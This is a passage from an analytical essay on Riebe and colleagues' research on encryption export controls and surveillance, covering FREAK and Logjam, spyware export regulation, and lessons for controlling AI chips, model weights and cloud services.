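Agencies can also pay companies to get around encryption. Riebe and colleagues describe a growing market in "surveillance as a service", citing the example of Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Spyware on a phone bypasses encryption, so it works regardless of key length or whether the messaging company cooperates. Riebe and colleagues treat this as outsourcing by intelligence agencies and warn that it makes responsibility even harder to establish.

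The sharpest recent dispute over access is in Britain, where Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection in February 2025 after receiving a secret government order. The feature keeps the keys to most iCloud data on the user's own devices. The government reportedly dropped that order and issued another. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the replacement is believed to apply only to the UK. On 19 November 2026 a tribunal confirmed for the first time that the government had served Apple with a notice of this kind. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, reports that a hearing on whether the notice is lawful should follow in the first half of 2027. A government spokesperson said Apple had helped investigators for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so."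 EU legislators considered requiring services to scan users' devices for child abuse images, but by early 2026 they had removed the language that made scanning compulsory.

### Did looser export rules help surveillance?

Riebe and colleagues do not set out their causal claim in steps. It comes to this:

1. Looser export rules helped American mass communication services spread around the world.
2. The companies behind those services held their users' data in a form they could read.
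3. US agencies obtained data from the companies by agreement, legal order or technical attack.
4. The looser rules therefore helped US surveillance.

There is good evidence that companies held readable data, at least until they adopted end-to-end encryption, and that agencies obtained it. Riebe and colleagues' argument is weakest on how the export rules affected the spread of the services. The main reform took effect in January 2000, before Facebook (2004), YouTube (2005) and Twitter (2006) began. It could still have helped these companies, but Riebe and colleagues offer no evidence that it did, such as a comparison with services from countries that had different rules.

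This is harder to believe because Riebe and colleagues themselves describe the services as platforms "which did not use strong encryption", and a platform without strong encryption did not need permission to export it. The reform may still have helped the platforms indirectly, because strong encryption in browsers made people abroad more willing to shop and bank online, and a larger internet gave the platforms more potential users. That is plausible, but the connection is much looser than the one in the article.

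Riebe and colleagues also write in their discussion that intelligence agencies "profited from the export restrictions", and in their conclusion that loosening those restrictions reinforced surveillance. Both could be true at different times or for different products, with weak keys exposing some traffic and popular services gathering the rest. But if strict and loose rules both count as helping the NSA, no export policy could count against the theory. The relevant comparison is with a world in which the 40-bit or 56-bit limit had stayed, where the agencies might have collected less from companies and read far more directly from the cables.

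Even a proven benefit would not explain why the government changed the rules. There is little testimony about its motive, and what Jarvis and Martin's interviews contain is mixed. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, recalled that the agency worried about encryption from large companies but had little fear of encryption from hobbyists and small firms, which it expected to make exploitable mistakes. The reform of 2000 freed the mass-market products of large companies, the opposite of what an agency with those worries would have wanted.

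William Reinsch of the Commerce Department recalled a consideration that better supports Riebe and colleagues' argument. If foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, he said, it was better that they bought American products than Israeli, Russian or French ones "that we didn't know anything about". Bruce McConnell, who helped lead the government's working group on encryption, recalled industry making a similar case, that foreign products would leave the government with less visibility. So some officials may well have seen an intelligence advantage in American companies' market share. Neither man described a plan to collect data from those companies.

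The companies also cooperate with the state less reliably than the causal claim requires. Rozenshtein (2018), in *Surveillance Intermediaries*, argues that they have financial and ideological reasons to resist it. They insist on formal procedure and litigate, design products that make surveillance harder, and rally legislators and the public. Apple did all three in its fight with the FBI. Rozenshtein thinks such resistance strengthens democratic control when it brings surveillance before Congress, the courts and voters, but weakens it when a company's design choice blocks access that the law allows.

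*Developments in the Law* (2018), in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that companies must still obey the statutes and constitutional rules on government requests for information, although they have much discretion in how critically they assess each request and how quickly they process it. Riebe and colleagues call the companies both allies and antagonists of the secret services. Their causal claim depends mostly on the companies acting as allies. It fits the years of PRISM reasonably well but the years after 2014 much less well, because by then the same companies were using strong encryption that prevented them from reading content themselves.

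### Export-grade ciphers in 2015

Internet measurements provide evidence about the export rules that does not depend on leaks or memories. In the 1990s, programmers built deliberately weak "export-grade" options into web software to comply with American law. Many servers still accepted them in 2015, fifteen years after the main reform.

In *A Messy State of the Union*, Beurdouche and colleagues (2015) tested how common TLS programs reacted to messages they should not have received. Some accepted a weak 512-bit RSA key even though they had asked for a strong one. An attacker between a user and a website could exploit this flaw, known as FREAK, if the site still supported export-grade keys. In scans at the University of Michigan in March 2015, more than a third of about 14 million websites with trusted certificates still supported them.

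A few months later, Adrian and colleagues (2015), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, described a related flaw called Logjam in Diffie-Hellman, the method by which two computers agree on a shared key. They scanned for servers that supported 512-bit export-grade encryption. After a week of computation on one set of standard parameters, they could break individual connections in about a minute. Because 82% of the vulnerable servers used those parameters, that computation exposed about 7% of the million most popular sites that offered encryption.

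They also estimated that a state could afford the same kind of attack on some 1,024-bit keys, and found that the leaked documents on the NSA's decryption of private networks were consistent with such an attack. This does not prove that the NSA used it, and neither study found an agency using export-grade ciphers to spy on anyone.

FREAK and Logjam show that the old restrictions continued to weaken security, for Americans as well as foreigners, long after the government had relaxed them. This lends some support to Riebe and colleagues' remark that agencies benefited from the restrictions, but not to the claim that the liberalisation helped surveillance, since the liberalisation allowed companies to stop shipping the weak ciphers.

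## Lessons for AI and other information technology

The 2022 article does not discuss AI. Riebe and colleagues end with recommendations about encryption and surveillance. They call for closer study of companies as intermediaries. In their view, the recent attempts to ban encryption that police cannot break should lead to an open debate about how to balance the competing security interests. They also call for research on the NSA's surveillance of people outside the United States and the EU, who have no political representation in the debate over what is proportionate.

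The wider lessons come from Riebe's dissertation and from two later textbook chapters that she wrote with Stefka Schmid and Christian Reuter.

### Riebe's conclusions about governance

Riebe treats encryption as an example of a controlled technology that came into everyday use. She argues that a government struggles to control the spread of a technology that sells well and that citizens, researchers and companies all use. She says the restrictions also affect ordinary users' security and many branches of trade. She concludes that the growth of online communication exposed the limits of export control.

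She also criticises how the American government adapted, calling it a "nontransparent politics of exceptions". "Exceptions" fits the record well, since the government kept the old threshold and exempted more and more products. "Nontransparent" fits less well, because the government published the exceptions, though they are hard to read, while it kept the surveillance programmes secret. Riebe adds that this policy turned communication platforms into surveillance intermediaries, but this claim depends on the weakly supported link between the export rules and the platforms' growth.

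Her third conclusion is that regulators should pay more attention to companies, both as makers of autonomous systems and as intermediaries. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, explain why governments find this difficult. A state that depends on private experts needs them to be good at their work, but strict control makes their expertise less useful. Fast technological change encourages governments to leave companies alone, while rivalry with other powers encourages governments to take control. Johansen and Kruck use these two pressures to explain why American policy on autonomous weapons moved from joint projects with companies to light regulation, then to building up the state's own capacity, and finally to strict regulation. They do not study encryption or exports, but their theory offers a reason for policy changes that Riebe mostly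 describes without explaining.

To discuss how far a government can control a technology at all, Riebe takes five factors from the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker:

- Embodiment: whether the technology consists of physical equipment, of information such as software and know-how, or of both.
- Maturity: how far it has moved from the laboratory to a finished product.
- Convergence: how far it combines different fields.
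- Rate of advance: how quickly it improves.
- International diffusion: how widely it has spread between countries.

Riebe and colleagues argue that these factors can change. Encryption spread much further, and mattered to far more people, once online mass communication and end-to-end encryption arrived. A 1990 judgement about how well encryption could be governed would have been out of date by 2000.

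She does not analyze the other four factors for encryption, and embodiment deserved more attention. Encryption software was easy to copy and rewrite abroad before most people had any use for it. So some of the failure that Riebe attributes to mass use may have come from trying to stop information at a border. This matters for AI because AI depends on both software and scarce physical equipment.

Riebe prefers "participatory governance", based on education, voluntary commitments and industry norms that researchers, companies and civil society work out together. She recognises that self-regulation needs institutional oversight and gives researchers extra work. She also cites interviews with engineers of self-driving vehicles, who knew about dual-use problems but had no procedures for discussing them.

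The history of encryption only partly supports this preference. People outside the security agencies changed the policy through lawsuits, lobbying and a bill in Congress, which are forms of participation but have little to do with training or voluntary codes.

### Autonomous weapons and AI patents

Riebe compares encryption with lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. When she wrote, governments had controlled encryption exports for decades but had not agreed on any regulation of these weapons. She and her co-authors analysed 43 documents from the UN talks of 2018. About half of the statements on the relationship between humans and machines placed the human above the machine, but the delegations disagreed about which functions a human must control. They usually named selecting and attacking a target, which Riebe found hard to separate from related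 functions such as identifying the target.

She also draws on the researcher Maaike Verbruggen, who expects autonomy to enter weapons through gradual automation, with no clear moment at which a system becomes an autonomous weapon. Autonomy has no obvious equivalent to key length, which gave regulators of encryption a number to write into law, even if that number became outdated.

The dissertation's most direct evidence on AI comes from the patent study by Schmid, Riebe and Reuter. They examined 2,438 citations in European patents to see whether inventions were passing between AI and weapons technology. They found no citations between the two fields and almost none between civilian and military companies. Companies mostly cited their own patents, and the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall did so 231 times.

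Riebe concludes from patent data that AI innovations spread between the civilian and defence sectors only to a very limited extent, which is surprising because people often call AI dual-use. But a company can put AI into a weapon without citing an AI patent, and it may keep military work secret. The data also end in June 2018, before large language models spread. The study is therefore weak evidence about military use of AI today, and Riebe acknowledges that diffusion may not be visible in patents yet.

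### Intrusion software

In *Dual-Use Information Technology* (2024), Riebe, Schmid and Reuter compare encryption, intrusion software and AI. Their 2026 version of the chapter, *Creative Uses of IT*, repeats the comparison in nearly the same words. Both versions date the American exemption for mass-market encryption to 1992, eight years before the main reform.

Intrusion software gets past a computer's defences to extract data or take control. States began regulating it after the Arab Spring of 2011, when reports showed that Western companies had supplied surveillance tools to repressive governments in the region. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added an entry to their dual-use list. It mainly covers systems that generate, deliver or control intrusion software, rather than the software itself.

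*Export Controls and Spyware*, a study by Bromley and Maletta (2025) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that companies and security researchers objected that this wording also described their own tools. A penetration tester attacks a client's network to find its weak points. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program may need to send code that exploits it to the program's maker, perhaps in another country. Both use an attacker's methods, and the researchers feared they would need licences for ordinary defensive work.

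In 2017 the Wassenaar members added notes that exempt vulnerability reporting and cyber incident response. The notes do not clearly exempt penetration testing tools, and some governments appear to use the entry to control the more advanced ones. This resembles how the United States has treated encryption, with a broad control followed by exceptions for legitimate users.

The older controls on encryption kept a means of protection away from foreigners, whereas the controls on spyware are supposed to protect people from governments, including the buyer's own, and so serve what Riebe calls human security. The Wassenaar list now restricts both encryption and some of the tools for getting around it.

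The EU went further in its 2021 revision of the dual-use regulation, which has a "catch-all" clause for surveillance tools that are not on any control list. Exporters need a licence if the authorities notify them that a tool may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war, and they must report any such risk they discover themselves. The European Commission must also publish yearly figures on exports of surveillance technology.

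Bromley and Maletta believe that export controls and sanctions have achieved significant results against the misuse of spyware. Controls make governments define the dangerous tools, create a record of who sells what to whom, and let governments prosecute companies that export without permission. But Bromley and Maletta found no report that any government or company had triggered the EU's new catch-all clause by giving notice, and by October 2024 only five member states had introduced the automatic licensing requirements that it permits.

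The licensing figures also suggest gaps. Member states reported only two cases involving digital forensics tools in 2021 and 2022, although at least 15 companies in the EU make them. Bromley and Maletta suggest that some of these products may fall below the list's technical thresholds.

Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) is more critical. Governments must consider human rights under the regulation, but the organisation thinks it does not do enough to make them refuse a licence. The regulation also relies on exporters to report risks that could cost them a sale.

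Human Rights Watch objects most strongly to the Commission's reporting guidelines of January 2024, under which member states list the types of technology separately from the countries that receive them. As a result, the annual report may show that intrusion software was exported, but often does not show which country received it. The Commission replied that fuller figures might have identified the exporters because there were so few of them. Human Rights Watch answers that the law calls for details of items and destinations, not company names.

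The organisation sent freedom of information requests to all 27 member states and found exports from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan and from Poland to Rwanda, among other cases. These exports show that the regulation did not stop sales to governments with poor human rights records, but not what the buyers did with the tools or how many sales the rules prevented. The Commission's evaluation of the regulation was due to begin by September 2026.

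American policy has relied more on naming companies. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus, and three other companies on its Entity List, so that anyone exporting American goods to them needs a licence. It added four companies from the Intellexa and Cytrox group in July 2023. A listing does not require a technical definition of spyware, and the government can use it quickly after abuse. It limits what these companies can buy from the United States but does not directly stop them from selling spyware elsewhere.

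### AI and the control lists

Riebe and colleagues write in both chapters that the Wassenaar Arrangement does not yet cover AI. They contrast this with the EU, which published ethical guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2019 and then wrote the AI Act. In 2026, they still describe the Act as a legal proposal from 2023, though it entered into force in August 2024.

Their statement about Wassenaar is correct if it means that the list has no general category for AI models. The list has long covered some powerful computers, whatever they run. Every change to it needs the agreement of all 42 members, including Russia, and according to Bromley and Maletta, agreement on new entries for emerging technologies has reportedly become more difficult since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In September 2025 the EU for the first time added items to its own list that the international regimes had not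 adopted.

European export law already covers some AI based on how it is used. In its October 2024 guidelines, the Commission named facial and emotion recognition as technologies that the catch-all clause might cover. It had earlier proposed controls on biometric tools in general, but industry and some member states resisted. In July 2024, the United States proposed requiring a licence to export facial recognition systems designed for mass surveillance.

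The largest omission from the chapters is American policy on chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. It set limits on a chip's computing power and on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading manufacturer, responded with the A800, which exchanged data slowly enough to stay within the rules. A year later the department changed the limits to cover the A800.

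In January 2025 the department extended chip licensing to most of the world, with exceptions for close allies, and added the first control on model weights. These are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware. The control covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations but exempted weights the developer had published. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced it would withdraw the whole rule and not enforce it.

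The earlier chip controls remained, but the department relaxed them in January 2026, when it began reviewing sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. AI hardware had been under American export control for more than three years when the second chapter appeared, but the control on models never took practical effect.

### How far the comparison with encryption goes

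Riebe and her co-authors conclude that export control has limited effect once a technology is in mass civilian use. They do not argue that AI will follow the course of encryption, but their conclusion seems to apply to AI as well. How well it applies depends on which part of AI a government tries to control.

Model weights resemble encryption more closely than chips do because they are information. Bromley and Maletta, writing about surveillance software, point out that enforcing controls on electronic transfers takes skills such as digital forensics, which smaller states may lack. A file of model weights poses the same problem. Chips are physical goods made in factories, and a foreign engineer cannot reproduce one from a published description the way programmers reproduced DES. Smugglers can still move chips, and a rival state can build its own chip industry, but both take longer than copying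 a file.

Foreign encryption products weakened the case for American export controls on cryptography, and freely published model weights have a similar effect on the case for controlling AI. The rule of January 2025 reflected this. It exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best published one, so progress in open models anywhere would have reduced what the United States controlled.

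Fixed technical thresholds have caused trouble in all three fields. The 56-bit limit became too broad, because every adequate cipher now exceeds it. The first chip limits were too narrow, because Nvidia could design a product that stayed below them, and Bromley and Maletta suspect that some forensics tools were designed the same way. A limit on training computation could also become too narrow. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability each year, after three years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using 1.25 × 10²⁵, and would no longer need a licence. Regulators can revise such numbers, as the Commerce Department did for chips in 2023, but for encryption they found it easier to add exceptions.

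Some scholars doubt that control lists suit general-purpose technologies. Riebe and colleagues cite Lin's argument that information technology is too general in purpose and too indirect in its harms to count as dual-use in the way that physics, biology and chemistry do. Riebe cites a similar objection from Mahfoud and colleagues, who say that treaties built on export controls cannot deal with the far-reaching consequences of brain research, and who suggest that industry and universities regulate themselves, including in AI. Bromley and Maletta's defence of export controls partly answers both objections, since a government can still learn from a licensing system who is selling a technology and to whom, even if the system fails to stop its spread.

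Cloud computing complicates export controls on AI because a customer abroad can use a model, or rent the chips to train one, without receiving either. Bromley and Maletta describe the same difficulty with spyware, which some companies appear to offer as an online service. Governments are still discussing how export controls should apply when the buyer only uses software on someone else's computer. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large training runs to the government.

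Under such a rule, cloud providers would become intermediaries between the state and their customers, somewhat like the companies in the 2022 article, though Riebe does not extend her argument to them. Their position would be more lasting than that of the messaging companies for a technical reason. WhatsApp could adopt end-to-end encryption because it only had to deliver messages, but a company that runs an AI model normally has to process the customer's text in readable form. The company can therefore still look for misuse, and a government can demand the text from it. When people run a published model on their own computers, no company can check their text for misuse or be made to hand it over.
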